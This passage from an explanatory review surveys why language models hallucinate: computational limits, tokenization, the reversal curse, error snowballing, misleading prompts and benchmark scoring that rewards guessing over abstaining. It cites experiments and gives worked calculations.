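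A transformer does only a fixed number of operations in sequence before writing each token, which limits what it can compute in that step. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal on transformers with limited numerical precision. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, such a transformer can't decide in one step whether a sufficiently large number is prime, or whether a route connects two cities in a sufficiently large network of flights.

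This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had to fail on 9677. There are only 2,262 primes below 20,000, few enough for a large model to memorise. A model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, since each new token allows more computation.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

One likely reason DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is that the model receives a number for each token rather than individual letters. Kalai and colleagues show the word split into the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K. The number for "EEP" doesn't show that the token contains two Es and a P. The model has to learn from other text how each token is spelled before it can count the letters.

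DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. It is a reasoning model, trained to write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. R1 spelled out the word and checked each letter in turn. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3's failure had more to do with the model than with the question being unusual, assuming that the two models had similar training data.

That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show how much tokenization contributes to the error, because both models receive tokens. A direct test would be to ask V3 the question again with spaces between the letters, which usually makes each letter a separate token. If V3 then counted correctly without a chain of thought, the input format would be a cause of the error, as the typed map was in *HalluWorld*.

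### Problems that take too long to compute

Decryption is an extreme case in which an answer follows from a rule but no practical program can find it. In Kalai and colleagues' example, the training text pairs encrypted messages with their originals, and a user asks for the decryption of a new message. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently tell a correct pair from a random one much better than by tossing a coin. Suppose the model, used as a judge, misclassifies more than a share (1 − β)/2 of the pairs, so that β limits its advantage over a coin. With M possible messages, their theorem gives

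error rate ≥ 1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − miscalibration

With a million messages, β = 0.01 and no miscalibration, the model decrypts incorrectly at least 99% of the time. More training pairs don't help if the cipher is secure, even though enough of them would usually determine the key in principle.

A model can still escape this bound by always answering "I don't know". The source never gives that answer, so the model's miscalibration is 1.

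This result specifies a kind of question in advance, whereas the computability argument constructs a truth that a given model gets wrong. It depends on the cipher being secure, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. People also rarely ask chatbots to break codes. For more natural hard problems, such as computations on graphs, Kalai and colleagues rely on experiments by others.

### Facts learned in one direction

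A model can also fail at a one-step inference. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 of the facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact was worded in 30 ways. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

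| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Models trained on statements that put a name before a description gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. But they could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt instead of the training data.

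With real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence because the second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, and because the training text probably puts the celebrity first more often. Some of the failures may also not have been false statements, since Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have declined some questions to protect privacy.

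Left-to-right training may explain the reversal curse. When a statement puts the name first, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but never the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. These results are direct evidence for this cause because changing the training method changed the models' performance.

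The gap between direct and reversed questions is much smaller in later models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it was reversed. Chain-of-thought reasoning cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had stored the link and could recognise it but not always recall it.

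Language models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. The test was strict, since a model had to answer each of four questions about a fact correctly most of the time. In models designed for reasoning, a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

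Fewer than 5% of responses were partial answers, abstentions or answers that could not be verified, so most failures were false statements. The prompts asked for only the answer, which may have discouraged abstaining. Limited memory is therefore a poor explanation for most of the strongest models' errors about facts this prominent, although it may contribute to errors about more obscure ones.

### One wrong step among many

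Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that it gets all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If any wrong step ruins the answer, this is also the probability that the final answer is correct. In practice, errors may not be independent, and a model may correct a mistake before using it. The table shows how much these two factors change the probability of a correct answer.

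| What happens during the 50 steps | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, 2% per step, no repair | 36% |
| The same, but the model repairs half its errors before using them | 61% |
| The same, but it repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| Half of tasks have no errors and half have 4% per step, no repair | 56% |
| Accuracy falls steadily from 98% to 90%, no repair | 4% |

The fourth row has the same average accuracy per step as the first, but a higher success rate because its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

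In 2023, Zhang and colleagues studied how language models fail to correct their own mistakes. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time. It answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and supported its wrong answers with false claims. When the researchers put these claims to GPT-4 in a new conversation, it identified 87% of them as false. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. The researchers call it snowballing when an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

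The low accuracy is partly due to the study's design. The correct answer was always yes in the set about primes and always no in the other two, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer would score close to zero. The recognition rates are stronger evidence because they show that the models could reject claims they had just made.

Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved a claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

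Kalai and Vempala accept that writing one token at a time may be a computational cause of hallucination in transformers. They compare it to producing a book, which can be printed a word at a time from start to finish but usually takes many revisions to write. They argue that it isn't a statistical cause, because next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole documents.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests the independence assumption more directly by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they need, so that only the execution can fail. Accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer, and models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning reduced it. The independence assumption is therefore too optimistic for models without reasoning. When one error makes the next more likely,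 the model makes more false statements and is less likely to recover, but the chance of a flawless chain doesn't change, because the first error has already ruled it out.

Whether models correct errors in their reasoning depends on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting a wrong step into a chain of thought and letting the model continue. The reported rate of self-correction was 66.3% on a test of sarcasm but near zero on multistep arithmetic and logical expressions. Models that didn't correct the wrong step weren't always wrong in their answers, because they sometimes ignored the step and calculated the result afresh. A human check of 500 cases found that the automated judge had counted some of these recalculations as corrections, so the reported rates are too high.

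These cases show why a false claim that appears twice doesn't prove that the first error caused the second. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) counts an error as propagating only if a later step depends on it, and notes that correcting a step doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

Checking early can stop an error from spreading. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of programs that were based on the older model GPT-4o and passed text to one another. With the same tools, checking the text between stages instead of only at the end reduced the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points.

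### Do reasoning models state fewer falsehoods?

Writing out the steps helps a model count letters and test primes because each step is easier than the whole problem. It can also help a model recall a single fact, though the reason is less obvious. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models answering with and without a chain of thought, which kept their stored knowledge constant. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 20.6% correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it.

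Part of the gain didn't depend on the content of the reasoning chain. When the researchers replaced the chain with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. The content can also help. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning but right after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly when the researchers named the other kings in the prompt.

Questions that need several steps gained no more than simple ones, although only about a tenth of the questions needed several steps. False facts in the chain are a particular risk for recall. The final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the chain was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because hard questions make both kinds of error more likely, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. Gekhman and colleagues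 didn't insert false facts to see whether the answer changed, so this is good evidence of a link but weaker evidence that false facts cause wrong answers.

An increase in correct answers doesn't guarantee fewer false ones, because a model may also abstain less. Comparisons of separately trained models are less favourable to reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) contrasts two developers' reports. DeepSeek found that R1 improved on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the same test, while OpenAI found more severe hallucination in its reasoning model o3. The paper attributes such differences to post-training. It found subtler hallucinations in models that had only learned from another model's outputs, and in models trained with rewards but not first fine-tuned on examples.

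*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on three tests. The researchers examined 200 errors by hand and traced most of them to wrong reasoning steps, but these errors came from a test in which models judge prepared answers instead of writing their own. The two models in a pair can also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

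Newer tests suggest that longer reasoning chains are not the main problem. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than others overall, even though they abstained more often when asked directly whether the thing exists. Yet more reasoning didn't raise the rate, and gpt-oss-20b did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *HalluHard* (2026), which uses open questions over several turns, finds that more reasoning effort doesn't consistently lower the hallucination rate. Models with stronger reasoning tended to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

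These results are compatible if reasoning helps a model find facts it has stored, while some kinds of reasoning training make it more likely to assert things it hasn't stored. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models as better at complex tasks but sometimes more prone to hallucination on simple ones. To test the training explanation, a researcher could give two copies of one base model the same post-training, but add reasoning training to only one. The comparison should count false answers and abstentions separately.

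### Identifying each mechanism

Each mechanism calls for a different controlled change.

| Mechanism | What to change, with all else fixed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The model type can't represent the rule | The number of earlier words the model can see | Proved for trigram models. For transformers answering in one step, proved if standard conjectures hold |
| Tokens hide the letters | Whether the prompt separates the letters | Known only from experiment, and only indirectly |
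| The problem is too hard to compute | Whether the model has the key and a program that applies it | Proved for calibrated models if the cipher is secure |
| The fact was learned in one direction | Whether training includes the reversed statement | Known only from experiment |
| Later steps build on a wrong one | Whether one step in the chain is true or false | The 36% follows from independence. Actual rates come only from experiments |

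For the last of these, the experiment also needs a chain in which the researcher rewords a step without changing its meaning, because any edit might change the steps that follow. Snowballing is even simpler to test. A researcher could make the model begin its answer about 9677 with "Yes" in some runs and "No" in others, then count how often it goes on to give a false factorisation in each case.

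## Prompts that lead to false answers

In the snowballing experiments, a false claim early in a model's answer led to more false claims later. The user's prompt can also contain the first false claim. Kalai and Vempala give the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named…", which no list of names can complete truthfully because there are no such elves.

Besides stating a false premise, a prompt can be ambiguous, resemble a familiar question that has a different answer, include wrong or irrelevant text, or give instructions that discourage correction. The prompt is a cause of the error if the model would have answered correctly had the user asked in another way. Otherwise, the prompt has only exposed an error with another cause, such as a missing fact.

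### False premises

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The definite description "the 15 elves" presupposes that the elves exist, and the iterative "again" in "Has she resigned again?" presupposes an earlier resignation. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) lists both types of expression among the triggers of presuppositions.

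A sentence that introduces a group's names usually goes on to list them, so a base model will probably do the same. Kalai and Vempala note that "actually never mind, I have no idea" is an unlikely continuation if the training text contains no such retractions. More training text can't supply the names of elves from an invented place, though it might help a model recognise that the place is invented.

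Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much the wording of a premise affects models' answers. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and asked about each one in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, for example, they asked neutrally whether it was true, more firmly by calling it widely accepted and requesting more evidence, and most strongly by demanding a report confirming it. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often three models, all with reasoning switched on, rejected false claims and accepted true ones.

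| Model | Claims | Neutral question | Claim presented as established | Report demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | False | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | True | 63.8% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | False | 79.2% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | True | 68.6% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 84.0% | 76.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True | 80.3% | 86.1% | 91.4% |

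Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of false claims when the question was neutral, so a false premise can't explain those failures. Presenting the claim as established raised the failure rate to 23.6%, a net increase of 7.6 percentage points.

The last column is harder to interpret because the task changes too. Someone who demands a report confirming a claim hasn't asked whether it is true, and a model may comply as it would with a request for a persuasive essay. But some of the reports included invented evidence as well as one-sided argument. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and found it in about 12%, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. For 57% of the 240 answers, the model's written reasoning had expressed uncertainty.

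Firmer wording generally raised accuracy on true claims, so it made models more agreeable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, presenting a claim as established raised accuracy by 5.8 points on true claims and lowered it by 7.6 points on false ones. With those effects, firm wording raises overall accuracy if more than about 57% of users' premises are true.

The same trade-off affects remedies. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that false premises are far more common in many benchmarks than in real questions, and reports that weak premise-checking makes ordinary answers worse. Suppose 5 questions in 100 have a false premise. A checker that catches 4 of them but wrongly objects to 10% of the other 95 prevents four errors and introduces nine or ten.

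Sometimes a false premise mainly exposes a gap in the model's knowledge. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts, some of which named software components that don't exist. The models fabricated on 94% of prompts about nonexistent npm packages, which are add-ons for JavaScript, but on only 33% of those about nonexistent Java interfaces. For the largest models, the rates were 87% and 15%. The rate is possibly higher for npm because there are so many real packages that a model can't distinguish an invented name from an obscure one. Asking neutrally whether the package exists would test this, since a answer of yes would show that the premise was not what misled the model.

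### Questions with more than one reading

A model may be able to answer every reading of a question correctly but be unable to identify which reading the user intends. Ambiguity in training documents is a different problem, because it can prevent the model from learning the facts.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If 50% of users mean the 1982 version, 30% the 2014 version and 20% the 1999 version, a model that knows all three casts but gives only one name can satisfy at most half of them. In general, for any model that gives only one answer, the share of users who get an answer to the wrong question is at least 1 minus the share who intend the most common reading. More training data can't lower this minimum, but the model can avoid it by listing all the answers or asking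 which version the user means.

The 2025 theorem doesn't include this minimum because it defines an answer's validity using only the prompt and response. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding a "hidden context" that is available to the evaluator but not to the model. Without one, the name of the 1982 actress is a valid answer whichever film the user means. If the model mentions the year, the statement is true, so it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense either. If the model leaves out the year, a user who has the 2014 film in mind will come away with a false belief.

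Su and Cardie tested how ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handle ambiguous questions. They sampled 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

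The recognition figures overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, because most were noticeably worse at identifying clear questions. A model that labeled a random 70% of all questions ambiguous would also identify about 70% of the ambiguous ones. These models are also old, and newer ones may ask for clarification more often.

The best evidence that missing details cause wrong answers comes from Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* They classified between 16% and over 50% of the questions in several widely used tests as underspecified, and models did significantly worse on these. Underspecified questions might also be harder for other reasons, so they rewrote the questions to include the missing details while keeping the reference answers the same, and accuracy consistently improved.

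They describe this as an upper bound on the effect, and an added detail may give the model a hint as well as settle the meaning. Some of the original "errors" may also have been true answers to another reading of the prompt. If so, the rewriting made the scoring more accurate but did not make the model more truthful.

Leaving a detail out of a prompt does more obvious harm when the model makes that detail up. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests that required calling a program, such as a restaurant search, with the right inputs. The models were least accurate when the user left out a required input, because they tended to invent one and call the program anyway. Models can also invent an input to fit a required format. In one example, the program needed the coordinates of Kumbo, and the sample answer gave a point more than 200 kilometres away.

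### Unusual questions that look familiar

When asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may choose lead because lead is heavier in most comparisons. A model that has memorised the puzzle will answer correctly, but it may then say "they weigh the same" when asked about a pound of feathers and two pounds of lead. As in overshadowing, the model follows a common pattern instead of the words that make the question different. But here it doesn't need to recall a rare fact, because the answer follows from the question.

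*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and an altered version of each with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Each model answered every question ten times. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick.

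The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%), so the altered riddles were not simply harder. Memorisation seems to partly explain the models' errors on them. Given the first 40% of each original, the models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle more fully were more likely to solve the original and less likely to answer the altered version correctly.

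The prompt probably also contributed to the errors. It asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, and none of the models used a reasoning mode, so they had little opportunity to check their first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on the altered versions, so the weakness varies among current models.

Since the two versions of each riddle have different correct answers, comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of resemblance. It would be better to compare the altered riddle with the same question in plain words, such as "What day is three days after Friday?" If a model answers the plain question correctly but answers the cowboy version as if it contained a trick, the familiar wording caused the error.

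### The same model with a different mix of questions

Distribution shift can change an error rate even if no question is misleading. Suppose a model gets 2% of common questions wrong and 40% of rare ones. The table shows its overall error rate for two groups of users.

| Common / rare questions | Errors on common questions | Errors on rare questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
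| 60% / 40% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 17.2% |

The error rate more than quadruples, although the model hasn't changed and would give the same answer to any particular question. The rate rises only because more of the second group's prompts are about facts the model hasn't learned.

The minimum error rate in the 2025 theorem applies only to the training mix. Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates for other mixes, which is reasonable if users ask rarer questions than the training data contains, but a different mix can also lower the rate. If the training data had the 60/40 mix and users asked questions in the 95/5 mix, the error rate would fall from 17.2% to 3.9%.

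A model's hallucination rate depends on the prompts it receives. Kalai and Vempala note that the rate would be very high if every user entered the single worst prompt for the model, and that a model that added nothing would never hallucinate if every prompt were already a complete document. A rate measured on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model hallucinates in another use.

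### Wrong or irrelevant text in the prompt

Users often paste a document into a prompt, and many chatbots retrieve passages from the web before answering. A model can then give a false answer by contradicting a correct passage or repeating a false one.

No known theorem makes the first kind of error necessary. A supplied passage can contain the answer, unlike training text that never mentions a person's birthday. A model that reads the passage correctly misclassifies no answers about it, so the Is-It-Valid theorem's lower bound on errors is no higher than zero. The model can also remain calibrated, because error-free training text would contain correct answers.

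Checking drafts against the passage also helps. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts contradict a correct passage, and a checker rejects 90% of these but also 5% of the good drafts. The share of bad answers among those that pass is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

A perfect checker would reduce this to zero. Real models can come close for simple questions, as GPT-5.5 did when reading facts directly from the scene in *HalluWorld*. Kalai and Vempala also cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which errors measured against a supplied source fell more than other hallucinations.

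This argument shows that a fix is possible, but a model may lack the ability to carry it out. A model that can't count the letters in a word won't reliably catch its own wrong count. Checking also won't catch answers that repeat a false passage. If 5% of passages in the example are wrong, the overall error rate will rise from 2.6% to about 7%.

Even a true passage can mislead a model. Suppose a user asks for a company's profit, meaning net profit, and the supplied table gives only operating profit. A model may copy the figure accurately, and a checker will find that the table supports it. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) examines errors of this kind in finance, in which the supplied context is true under a different interpretation of the question. The paper also cites earlier work in which irrelevant or counterfactual context misled models.

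Schuster and colleagues found that when passages conflict, repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. If several websites copy the same mistake, this could lead a model that retrieves them all to repeat it.

But supplied passages often help. In the tests by Su and Cardie, adding retrieved Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. It also made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question is answerable. Their experiment doesn't measure the harm from false passages, because they didn't deliberately insert any.

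### Instructions on length and tone

An instruction that contains no false information can still make a correct answer harder to give. Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral instructions with requests to be brief, using questions based on both reliable and unreliable sources. One question, taken from a satirical article, asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Rejecting the premise takes at least a sentence, which is longer than the single word needed to name a country.

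Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the detail needed to reject a false claim. Another possibility is that they give the model less room for intermediate steps. To test these explanations, a researcher could let a model reason at length in private but limit its final answer to a few words. The errors should disappear if the model lacked room to work out the answer, but remain if it lacked room to correct the user.

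The same instruction can also affect models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brevity cut the median length of large models' answers by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' answers by only 15%. A small model that seems unaffected by the instruction may not have followed it.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confident the user sounded, from "Could it be true that…" to "I firmly believe that…". Ten of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting false or controversial claims when the user sounded more confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. This agrees with the results of Sathyanathan and colleagues, although in Le Jeune's study the task stayed the same at every level of confidence.

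More pressure doesn't always produce more falsehoods. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested three models that take images as well as text, using prompts that had no correct answer. Fabrication rose sharply from the mildest prompts to slightly more directive ones, but the most coercive prompts sometimes led to refusals or less confident answers. Instructions can also discourage guessing, for instance by stating a penalty for wrong answers.

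### Separating the prompt from the gap it exposes

To test whether a prompt causes errors, a researcher should start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly in plain wording, then change one feature at a time.

- For a false premise, state a wrong answer as accepted fact. As a control, state something true and unrelated with the same confidence.
- For ambiguity, remove only the detail that settles which reading the user means.
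- For resemblance, reword the question to look like a well-known riddle without changing the correct answer.
- For supplied text, add a passage with one wrong detail. As controls, use the correct version of the passage and an irrelevant one of the same length.
- For instructions, ask for a few words or a definite answer, and compare the result with a neutral instruction.

If a model can answer questions in plain wording but gives more false answers when the prompt changes, the new prompt is the cause, because the model already had what it needed to answer. For questions it can't answer in plain wording, the prompt may affect whether it guesses or abstains, but it doesn't cause the gap in the model's knowledge.

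We can use arithmetic to work out the effect of a changed mix of questions and the minimum share of users whose intended question a single answer must miss. Getting a rate for a real chatbot also requires data on what its users ask and what they mean. We know the effects of false premises, familiar wording, supplied text and instructions only from experiments. The evidence is strongest for false premises, where Sathyanathan and colleagues varied the wording while keeping the claim fixed, and weakest for false passages.

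## Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

Missing facts, full memory, faulty reasoning and misleading prompts can all leave a model without a reliable answer, but it could still say "I don't know" instead of stating a false one.

A base model rarely outputs "I don't know" when it should. It imitates the people who wrote its training text, and people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it. A calibrated base model therefore abstains about as often as those writers did, and on the questions they couldn't answer rather than the ones it can't answer itself. Post-training could teach the model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers judge their models by tests that reward it.

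### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining always scores 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so guessing that answer has an expected score above 0. A random guess at a birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

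Suppose two models answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Binary grading puts the second model ahead, 64 to 60, although it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine used binary grading, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Four of the ten tests use language models as graders, and these may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Binary grading also gives no credit for answers that are true but vague, such as "sometime in autumn" when the question is Kalai's birthday.

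A search engine doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention.

### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. Under binary grading, answering earns 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, which scores 0.

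In general, let the penalty for a wrong answer be t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The table gives the expected score for answering at several confidence levels.

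| Confidence | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% confident gains 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions require it to abstain.

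Many hallucination tests penalise wrong answers, as several national exams do or once did, including India's JEE and the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the usual practice. The first is to state the confidence threshold in the question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of models depends on how large it happens to be, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. Stating the penalty lets one model be best at every threshold, by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

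The second change is to add these thresholds to the main tests, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Another specialised hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

The 2026 version of the paper in *Nature* calls for "open-rubric" tests, which give the model the scoring rules, and includes an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the notes accompanying the code, the researchers put all 4,326 questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. Because each model answers the same questions every time, the experiment can show whether instructions alone change how often a finished model guesses, but not whether binary tests made the models guess in the first place.

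In their post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, and the results show how much the choice of score matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, though, it was still wrong more often than right, so with a penalty of 1 point it would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

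### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A penalty helps only if the model has some way to estimate whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others in which a model's replies to plain questions and its internal activity both helped predict whether its answers were accurate. They also cite studies in which researchers detected hallucinations by asking related questions and looking for inconsistent answers. DeepSeek-V3 showed this kind of inconsistency when it gave the three different birthdays for Kalai.

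It can be easier for a model to detect that it lacks an answer than to produce a correct one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides more direct evidence. At first, the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. The researchers then trained it with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the PopQA questions it still answered, its accuracy rose to 40.2%, compared with 22.3% before the training. The gain on GPQA was smaller, with accuracy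 reaching 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well the model chose which questions to decline. On PopQA, its right answers fell from about 22% of all questions to 18%, while its wrong answers fell from about 78% to 27%. Had it declined the same number of questions at random, its right answers would have fallen to 10%. If its other answers didn't change, it would have answered only about one in thirteen of the declined questions correctly. So the model could already identify many of its guesses, but its original training did little to encourage it to decline those questions.

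The remaining 27% are harder to prevent. A model may be confident in a false answer because its training text repeats a myth or because it follows a strong but misleading pattern, and measuring its uncertainty doesn't reveal these errors.

Models can also give wrong answers when they have the relevant knowledge. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, models failed to recall facts they had stored. Abstaining in these cases would prevent a false statement, but it would also forgo a correct answer that a chain of thought might recover. The snowballing experiments show another kind of error, in which GPT-4 made false claims that it could later reject.

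A researcher can separate these cases by asking a question repeatedly, then asking it again while letting the model reason first or choose from several options. Answers that vary and never improve suggest ignorance, while a wrong answer that becomes right with reasoning or options suggests failed recall. If the model repeats one wrong answer in every form, it has probably learned a falsehood.

### What training does to abstention

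Early work on this problem studied fine-tuning on example questions and answers. If an example gives a confident answer that the base model doesn't know, the model may learn to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the fact. A 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and raise them later. Much recent work concerns rewards, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

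In reinforcement learning with a binary reward, the developer scores each response in training as a binary test would. *KARL* (2026) found that this reward raised accuracy but stopped models from abstaining at all and led to high hallucination rates. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes a similar point about search agents, models that look things up before answering.

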